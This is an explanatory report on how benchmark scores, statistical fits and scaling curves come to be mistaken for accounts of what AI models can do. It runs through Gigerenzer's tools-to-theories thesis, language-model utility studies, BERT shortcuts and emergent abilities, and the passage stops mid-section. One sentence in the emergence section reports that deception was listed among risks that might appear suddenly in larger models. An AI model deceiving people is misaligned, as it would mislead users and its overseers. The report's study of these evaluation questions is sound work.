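# How AI evaluation metrics and tests come to stand in for accounts of model capabilities

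## How a measuring tool becomes a theory

AI evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems to learn what they can do and how they tend to behave. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. They also run statistical tests on the scores and fit curves to them. Readers often take the resulting numbers as an account of what happens inside the system. In this report, substitution means treating the output of a measuring procedure as an account of what produced that output.

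Suppose a language model, a program trained to continue text, answers 92 of 100 school mathematics problems correctly. Its developer publishes the score and says the model can reason mathematically. When a journalist asks why the model does so well, the developer answers that it reasons. This explanation is circular, because the score is the only evidence that the model reasons. The model may well reason, but it could also have produced the same answers by recalling close copies of the problems from its training data.

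### Four uses of a result

An evaluator can use a test score to describe past performance, predict new performance, measure an abstract property or explain the answers by a mechanism. Description needs the least support. To report that a model, with a particular prompt, got 92 of 100 problems right, the evaluator needs only a correct answer key and an honest record. To predict that it will get about 92 per cent of fresh problems right, the evaluator must also assume that they resemble the old ones and that the model had not seen the old ones before the test. Even then, chance leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way, because the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points.

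Reasoning is an example of a construct, an abstract property that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from test results. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a test result as a measure of the construct. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that requires. For mathematical reasoning, the evidence might include scores that stay the same when the names in the problems are changed, and agreement with other tests of the same ability.

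A mechanistic explanation must identify the steps inside the system that turn a problem into an answer. One model might do the arithmetic in stages while another matches each problem to a stored template, and both might score 92. To tell them apart, a researcher needs either problems on which the two mechanisms give different answers or a way to intervene on the models' internal workings.

Statistical models make it easy to slide from one of these uses to another because many of them contain a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain patterns in observed scores. If pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, a statistician can posit a single quantity, call it ability and estimate it for every pupil. The estimates may predict later scores very well, but that doesn't show that a single thing inside each pupil causes all the scores, since a collection of overlapping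 skills could produce the same pattern. Reification is the mistake of treating such an abstraction as a thing that exists and has effects. The classic dispute over it concerns factor analysis, a method for extracting a few latent variables from many scores.

### The tools-to-theories thesis

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *From Tools to Theories* (1991) that a group of influential theories of the mind began as methods of data analysis. By tools he means the methods scientists use to evaluate theories, whether physical, like clocks, or analytical, like significance tests. In his account, scientists who routinely use a tool draw new metaphors and concepts from it, and a scientific community that knows the tool more readily accepts the resulting theories. Gigerenzer thought that these theories came neither from new data nor from a lucky guess, the usual explanations of discovery.

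The tool that most interested Gigerenzer was statistical inference. The main techniques existed by the 1920s, but experimental psychologists took little interest in them before 1940, then adopted them quickly. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments at leading American universities taught the methods of the statistician R. A. Fisher, and by 1955 more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading journals used inferential statistics to justify their conclusions. Gigerenzer takes 1955 as the rough date by which the tool had become an institution. If he is right, theories of the mind as a statistician should be rare and unwelcome before that date and common after it.

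### Signal detection

From the early nineteenth century, psychologists used thresholds to explain how loud a tone must be for a listener to hear it. On this account, a listener hears a sound if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, and can tell two sounds apart if their effects differ by more than a fixed amount. Edward Titchener counted about 44,000 of these just noticeable differences and regarded them as the elements of the mind.

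In 1954 W. P. Tanner and John Swets proposed a different account, signal detection theory, which follows the method of hypothesis testing devised by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. A statistician of their school starts with two hypotheses and works out how the data would be distributed under each. She then computes a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed data are under one hypothesis and under the other. Finally she accepts or rejects according to a cut-off, which she has chosen by weighing the costs of the two possible errors. Signal detection theory has the mind do the same. Noise alone produces one distribution of internal values, and a signal added to the noise produces another. For a sensory value *x* the listener answers "yes, there is a tone" if

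f(x | signal and noise) / f(x | noise) > β,

where β is the listener's decision criterion. The two errors are false alarms, in which the listener reports a tone that was not there, and misses.

Suppose noise alone produces values that follow a normal distribution around 0, a tone moves the mean to 1, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. A listener who says yes to any value above 0.5 detects 69 per cent of the tones and gives false alarms on 31 per cent of the silent trials. A more cautious listener who says yes only above 1.5 detects 31 per cent of the tones, with 7 per cent false alarms. According to the theory, both hear equally well, because the distance between the two distributions is the same. An experimenter who counted only detected tones would conclude that the cautious listener hears worse.

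The theory changed what psychologists recorded and asked. As far as Gigerenzer could tell, experimenters had not commonly recorded false alarms and misses separately before, and nobody had asked how to shift a listener's criterion. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory appeared inconsistent with much of the existing data, and they criticised the form of those data, so existing data did not prompt the change. Tanner later described his model as a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and in unpublished flowcharts he drew a little statistician at work in the brain. Other researchers extended the theory to recognition memory and eyewitness testimony.

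The theory's origin is more complicated than the thesis suggests. According to Acoustics Today (2015), it took shape in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where researchers studied how radar and sonar operators pick weak signals out of clutter. *Rediscovering the Past*, an article on the theory's prehistory, credits the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner with first using Gaussian error (the bell curve of measurement errors) in a theory of human discrimination. So the idea may have reached psychology through military engineering, with older roots in Fechner, and owed less to the statistics psychologists routinely used in their laboratories. That weakens the claim about discovery in this case but not the claim about acceptance, since the psychologists who took up the theory had by then learned to think in terms of two hypotheses and two kinds of error.

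### Causal attribution

His second main example is a more direct transfer. Fisher's analysis of variance tests whether a factor makes a difference by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes in much the same way. Suppose Anna laughs at a comedian. People attribute her laughter to the comedian if nearly everyone laughs at him and Anna seldom laughs at others. They attribute it to Anna if nobody else laughs and she laughs at every comedian. By the time Kelley wrote, about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used analysis of variance. His theory drew more than 900 references within a decade.

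Gigerenzer points to signs that analysis of variance shaped Kelley's theory. Before Kelley, Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots and found that they saw one dot launch or chase another directly, without inference. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Analysis of variance needs repeated observations, so experimenters after Kelley told their subjects how often events occurred, information that had played no role in Michotte's or Piaget's work. Research narrowed from many kinds of cause to the one kind that psychologists used the technique to study. *How to Explain Behavior?* (Gigerenzer, 2020) makes the general point that a tool fixes the input that researchers present to the people they study. If an experimenter supplies only frequencies, the subjects can reason only from frequencies, and the results will seem to support a statistical theory of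 causal judgement whether or not people reason that way when they aren't given frequencies.

### Brunswik and Thurstone

To test his thesis, Gigerenzer looked for people who had the right idea too early. He found one early case of the metaphor and one of the mathematics.

The metaphor came from Egon Brunswik, who began describing the perceiving organism as an intuitive statistician at Berkeley in the 1940s. Brunswik had recently begun analysing his own data with correlations, and he proposed that the perceptual system also calculates correlations to infer its surroundings from uncertain cues. His colleagues mostly misunderstood or rejected the idea. Correlation was the tool of a rival group, the psychologists who studied differences between individuals, and the experimentalist Ernest Hilgard dismissed it as "an instrument of the devil". Interest in Brunswik's models picked up only in the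 mid-1960s, after his death. The case fits the thesis, but the idea may also have been poorly received because it was unclear. Gigerenzer himself reports that Brunswik took several years to state the analogy clearly.

The mathematics came from Louis Thurstone. In 1927 he published a "law of comparative judgment", in which each stimulus produces an internal value that varies from one occasion to the next, and a person who compares two stimuli picks the one with the higher value at that moment. If the values for *x* and *y* are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and variances σ², then

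P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means one unit apart and variances of 1, *x* wins 76 per cent of the comparisons. Gigerenzer calls this model formally equivalent to signal detection theory. Yet Thurstone never added a decision criterion or a weighing of errors. In models like his the randomness stands for whatever the experimenter cannot control or does not know. In signal detection theory it stands for the ignorance of the mind itself, which has to cope with an uncertain world. When Duncan Luce reviewed Thurstone's work fifty years later, he found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no awareness of so small a step.

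Two cases are a weak test, and Gigerenzer acknowledges that he knows of only one of each kind. Thurstone's case also matters because the same equation was part of both a theory with an inner statistician and a theory without one, so even a perfect fit to the data could not have shown which theory was true.

### Habits that travel with the tool

Customs about how to use a tool can pass unnoticed into a theory based on it. Nineteenth-century astronomers already had significance tests, but they trusted their theories and used the tests to reject suspect observations, whereas twentieth-century psychologists trusted their data and used the tests to reject hypotheses. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had lived among the astronomers, he would have described a mind that starts from expectations and tests the evidence against them.

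Another custom was to teach statistics as if it gave one correct answer to every problem. Gigerenzer finds it again in the research of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors of judgement. In one of their problems, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Kahneman and Tversky applied Bayes's rule with the city's cabs as the starting probabilities:

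(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.41.

Their subjects' median answer was 0.80, which the researchers attributed to neglect of the base rate, the share of blue cabs in the city. But that share need not equal the chance that a cab in this kind of accident is blue. Someone who starts from even odds gets exactly 0.80, and a Neyman-Pearson analysis yields anything from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on what one assumes about the witness. If several answers are defensible, distance from one of them is a poor basis for a theory of error.

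Psychologists also tended to apply tests without checking the assumptions behind them. In another study by Kahneman and Tversky, subjects judged whether a described person was an engineer or a lawyer and seemed to ignore how many of each were in the pool. Those numbers matter only if the descriptions were drawn at random. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let subjects draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, the subjects no longer ignored the numbers. Gigerenzer was a party to this dispute, and Kahneman and Tversky stood by their interpretation of the cab problem.

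Gigerenzer offered tools-to-theories as a heuristic of discovery, a way for scientists to find ideas, and he wrote that starting from a tool does not make a theory bad. His best example of a fruitful transfer comes from outside psychology. Astronomers used the bell curve to handle errors around the true position of a star. Adolphe Quetelet applied it to society, with an ideal average person in place of the star and real people as the errors. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann then reasoned that gas molecules might behave like Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers, and statistical mechanics grew from that idea. In 2020 Gigerenzer repeated that tools can lead to useful and general theories, provided that someone closely examines the assumptions they bring. Substitution happens when nobody examines those assumptions and people mistake the tool's fit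 for evidence of the mechanism.

### Operationalism and Goodhart's law

Operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. On this view, length is what one gets by laying down a ruler, and "mathematical reasoning" could mean the score on a named benchmark. A consistent operationalist makes no claim about anything beyond the score, and so cannot mistake it for an account of a model's capability. But the concept then no longer explains anything, and a second benchmark with different problems measures a second concept. The mistake becomes possible when someone defines reasoning by a score and then uses the word in its ordinary sense, which implies an ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

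Goodhart's law concerns incentives. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when people make it a target. If developers train a model on problems much like those in a benchmark, the score can rise while the underlying ability barely improves. Substitution can happen without this pressure, because a reader can mistake a score for a mechanism even on a benchmark that no developer has tried to beat. A heavily gamed benchmark will also mislead a reader who only wants to predict how a model will perform.

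### Thurstone's model and language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's equation to the preferences of language models. They took 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and fitted the equation to the choices, which gave every event a mean and a variance. The larger the model, the better the fitted equation predicted choices held back from the fitting. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues read the fitted numbers as utilities, decision theorists' term for numbers that rank outcomes by preference, and concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also found that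 simple linear predictors could recover the utilities from the models' internal activations, and that on open-ended questions the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The predictors show that the activations contain the information, but not whether a model uses it to choose. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same fit to 144 scenarios and treats the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent the preferences are.

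The main objection is that the answers depend on how one asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the most quoted result, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a four-point scale that forced a choice, the model again ranked countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair, and all 11 countries tied. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their utilities held up across seven languages and several rewordings, but they always forced a choice between two options. As with Kelley's frequencies, the procedure allowed only the kind of data that the theory could use. The objection is limited, though, because it rests on one model and one question, and Khan and colleagues averaged ratings where the original study had fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues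 had also warned that a model may deny such preferences when someone asks outright, so the neutral answers could reflect trained politeness rather than a lack of preference.

A better test measures what the models do outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. Blind judges (themselves language models) preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. On these tasks, the utilities predicted the models' choices very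 well but had no detectable effect on the quality of their writing. However, the promised rewards were only sentences in a prompt, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences did match a model's advice on donations.

Models may not even have a single preference ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) put repeated pairwise questions to seven open-weight models. In nearly all cases, they rejected the hypothesis that a model has one ordering with the same kind of noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which the noise can differ between outcomes, but it still cannot produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B on a set of moral dilemmas. A mixture of several orderings often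 predicted the choices better, but Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had such orderings, and do not present the mixture as a mechanism.

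## Test-set accuracy taken as an account of how models generalise

Most published scores in machine learning come from a held-out test set. A researcher divides a collection of labelled examples into two parts, trains a model on one part and scores it on the other. If the model does well on examples it has never seen, people say that it generalises, and they can easily go on to say that it has learned the task.

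*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the rise of test-set evaluation to the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had heard many grand promises about AI and needed to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It gave researchers public training data for narrow, concrete problems and scored their systems on unseen data. To judge progress this way, the agency did not need to know how the systems worked.

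### What the split guarantees

Take a model *f* and a test set of *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct label *y*. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test error is the average loss,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The researcher wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the distribution that the examples come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the test error as an estimate of the expected error. The test examples must be independent of the model, so they cannot be used in training. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 examples and a true error rate of 16 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is 0.4 percentage points. Holding out test examples also exposes memorisation, because a model that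 had merely stored its training examples would do badly on the test examples.

The expected error depends only on which answers the model gives and how often each input comes up. Inputs that the distribution never produces don't affect it. If two models disagree on 1 per cent of the inputs that the distribution produces, their expected error rates can't differ by more than one percentage point, however differently they arrive at their answers. A model that works out who did what to whom and a model that counts shared words can therefore earn the same score, as long as the sentences that would separate them are rare. Drawing more test examples from the same source makes the estimate more precise but leaves those sentences just as rare.

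### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much such models can differ. BERT is an early language model from Google that researchers adapted to particular tasks by further training, known as fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies all started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

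All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 standard MNLI examples not used in training. They also made similar mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples, and all 100 mislabelled the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set built to detect three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the words swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

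A score near zero is stronger evidence of the shortcut than a score near 50 would be, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer every time. The best copies' results are harder to interpret, because at 66 per cent they were only modestly above chance and had not mastered the difference between subject and object. The copies varied much less on passive sentences where the same shortcut fails, and none got more than 4 per cent of these right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 copies, which found that the copies that followed the shortcut lay in a separate low-loss region of the space of possible weights from those that generalised better. This suggests that the copies had learned different solutions and that the spread on HANS was more than noise.

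D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently when conditions change. A developer who picks one of these models by its test score therefore doesn't know how it will behave under new conditions.

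### Repeat runs of newer models

Later work suggests that training can be more stable. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of the open Pythia language models from scratch, using nine random seeds at each of five sizes. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was stronger on frequent words than on rare ones. Some of the variation seen among the BERT copies may therefore fade in larger models.

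Models that give similar answers may still compute them differently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks how well the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, learns to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Performance followed nearly the same path for every seed, but the most important attention heads, which carry information between words, were in different layers. This difference is milder than the one between syntax and word-counting, because a head in layer two might do the same job as a head in layer four. The PolyPythias runs stop at 410 million parameters, and today's leading models are far larger and too expensive to train a hundred times. It is not known whether one of them would behave the same way if it were retrained.

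### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the same kind of question, whereas McCoy and colleagues changed it. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image-recognition research for years. Researchers had compared so many models on the same test images that the best scores might have reflected adaptation to those particular images, which would violate the first of the three conditions. Recht and colleagues therefore built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could.

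Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The newest and most heavily tuned models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if adaptation to the old test sets had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. If so, a difference too subtle for careful experimenters to avoid was enough to break the assumption that old and new images came from one fixed distribution.

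Freiesleben and Zezulka review several follow-up studies in which scores again varied but rankings stayed stable. In one, six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a quite different set of photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks for much the same reason. But a stable ranking does not show how the models reach their answers. If every model recognised cows by the grass around them, the model that did this best would come first on any collection in which cows stand on grass.

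### Significance tests

A claim that one model beats another often comes with a statistical test. Suppose model A answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, and model B answers 84 per cent of another 1,000 from the same source. If all the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1000) = 0.0172,

and *z*, the difference divided by its standard error, is 0.04 / 0.0172, or about 2.3. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 2 per cent of the time. The result is decent evidence that B would also do better on further questions of the same kind, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 7.4 points.

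The cause of the gap is still unknown. B may reason better than A, follow the required answer format more reliably, have been trained on similar questions, or have learned a shortcut that A did not. Each of these would produce the same *z*, and a larger sample would raise *z* without ruling any of them out.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Few benchmarks are made that way. Their makers write questions or gather them from exams and websites, so the population is whatever those questions happen to resemble. Miller also writes that the assumption lets researchers study "the underlying skill that the eval is attempting to measure". In his formulas, this quantity is the mean score over the unseen population, and calling it a skill adds a claim that the formulas don't need. He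 doesn't assess the merits of particular benchmarks, so he probably uses the phrase for convenience, but it makes it easy to mistake an estimated mean score for an account of what a model can do.

His practical advice can change the conclusion about whether two models differ. Some benchmarks ask many questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. On DROP, one such reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once he allowed for this grouping. If grouping doubled the standard error in the example above, *z* would fall to 1.2 and the evidence for a difference would be weak. Giving both models the same questions has the opposite effect, and *z* would rise to 3.3 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Under similar assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions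 to detect a three-point difference four times out of five.

These calculations compare two finished models. Someone who claims that B's training method is better also needs to know how much the score varies when training is repeated. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the standard-sized BERT on a single task. The standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the expected error was 0.21. Most of the apparent difference between good and bad runs came from the particular test questions. The runs in the top 15 per cent on the task's validation set, a separate held-out set, beat the average on its test set by just 0.09 points. Runs of the larger BERT varied by 2.24 points on the test set, but nearly all of that reflected real differences between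 the models.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. It relates a language model's loss, here a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to the resources spent on it. In the best-known version, from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Developers use the curve to divide a budget. The computing cost is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, and the formula then implies that the best model size grows as the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). At 0.5, model and data should grow at the same rate.

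Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 training runs to estimate the balance between model size and training data in three ways. One method, fitting a formula to the results, disagreed with the other two. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla, the model they built on their findings, used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again.

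| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | β/(α + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 0.454 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.513 |

The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter and agrees with the other two methods. The original team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The early stop also explains the team's confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the practical advice still holds when the analysis is perturbed in various ways.

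Better software doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) constructed artificial data for which two curves both came within 1 per cent of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the original range of computing power, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published sets of training runs, including those for Meta's Llama 3, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146, although part of that spread came from imperfect fitting. The choice of formula also affects extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival to the Chinchilla formula. On one dataset the two formulas explain 99.8 and 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, but when extrapolated in model size the rival's error is about a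 third of the Chinchilla formula's.

Theorists have derived the same curve from quite different mechanisms, so even a curve that forecast loss perfectly would not show why loss falls as it does. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model acquires separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Suppose that text needs the *k*-th most useful skill with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that the model learns the most useful skills first. A model with *n* skills still does badly on text that needs any of the others, and the probabilities of those others add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's parameter count *N*, and the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as 1/N^α.

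Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a power law without assuming separate skills. They suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface with *d* dimensions and approximates the right answers on it with flat patches. Covering the surface takes about 1/s^d patches of width *s*. If the number of patches grows in proportion to the network's size *N*, *s* shrinks as 1/N^(1/d). The error of a flat patch on a smooth curve is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴ and the loss falls as 1/N^(4/d). If α equals 4/d, the separate-skills account predicts the same curve, so the two accounts can't be distinguished by measuring loss against model size.

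Both teams looked for evidence beyond the curve. Sharma and Kaplan measured *d* separately, from the distances between neighbouring points inside trained networks. Their measurements matched the prediction well in small networks whose *d* they could control. For GPT-type language models, the observed exponent of about 0.076 implies a *d* of 53, but they measured at least 90. Their theory allows a larger *d* when the data have a simple structure, so the result is consistent with the theory but supports it only weakly.

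Michaud and colleagues derive that the exponent for data should equal α/(α + 1). The refitted Chinchilla value of α would then give 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The mismatch may come from the added assumption about how many examples a skill requires rather than from the idea of skills. Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on a few individual tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, as their theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that several skills contribute to predicting each token in this second group. They may be right, but if the theory can explain both patterns, observing either one is weak evidence for it.

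Other explanations have followed. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive a power law from the interference between features that a model packs into too few dimensions, and report that four families of open models match it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contrasts the mainstream view, in which the power law comes from power laws already present in the data, with a newer one in which it arises without them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows. From these two statistics they calculated the exponent for data, with no adjustable parameters. It closely matched the exponents they then measured in models trained on two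 collections of text. Their theory covers only the case in which data are the bottleneck, but they did not fit the exponent to the models' results, so the comparison could have shown it to be wrong.

### Conditions for inferring more than a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from educational testing the idea that a score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. They distinguish five inferences and give sufficient conditions for each.

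| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model's expected error or rank on the benchmark matches the observed one | Test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The result carries over to other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores are informative about other metrics |
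| Conceptualisation | The result holds for the task in general | The benchmark problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are diverse and the data plentiful; researchers measured the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score according to a given rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

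The BERT copies meet the condition in the first row but not the one in the second, since their MNLI scores did not carry over to HANS. The conclusion may still be true when a condition fails, because weaker conditions are sometimes enough. But the score alone no longer supports it, and the researcher must find other evidence or claim less.

Low scores also don't show, on their own, that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, sociologists invited researchers to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and family hardship, from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. But the survey had 12,942 variables, far too many for so few families, and it missed influences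 that researchers found when they later interviewed 40 of the children and their families. One girl with better grades than predicted, for example, had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions of such outcomes from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

They add two conditions for claims about the capabilities of language models. A plausible theory must define the capability and relate it to other capabilities, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with that capability. They concede that psychologists have struggled for decades to meet such conditions for people. Such a theory is even harder to develop for language models, because researchers don't yet know how the models' processing works or whether comparing it with human thought makes sense.

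## Sudden jumps in scores taken as new abilities

As language models grow, their loss on ordinary text falls smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. A family of models may do no better than guessing at several sizes and then do much better at the next one. In the early 2020s, many researchers interpreted such jumps as new abilities that appear once a model is large enough.

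### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that one could not predict such an ability simply by extending the trend from smaller models. They compared the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

The main evidence in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" was eight plots of scores from earlier work against the computing power used in training. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no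 better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the change of architecture they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could shift. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, perhaps because of better training data. They also wrote that they had few compelling explanations for the jumps. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, was less careful. It credits their paper, by then cited more than 5,500 times, with making the phase transition "concrete and rigorous", although the paper's plots show only scores.

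The claim also mattered for safety, because tests on today's models give little protection if a dangerous ability can appear without warning in the next larger model. Wei and colleagues listed deception and writing harmful content among the risks that might emerge this way. In 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), they warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

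### How a metric can produce a jump

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps result from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match, a common metric, gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰. A modest improvement in *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore raises the score more than fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.60.

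To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*. The chance of getting one token right is the exponential of minus the loss, so for an answer of *L* tokens

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^L,

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. In the invented family below, every tenfold increase in size halves the loss, and an answer has ten tokens.

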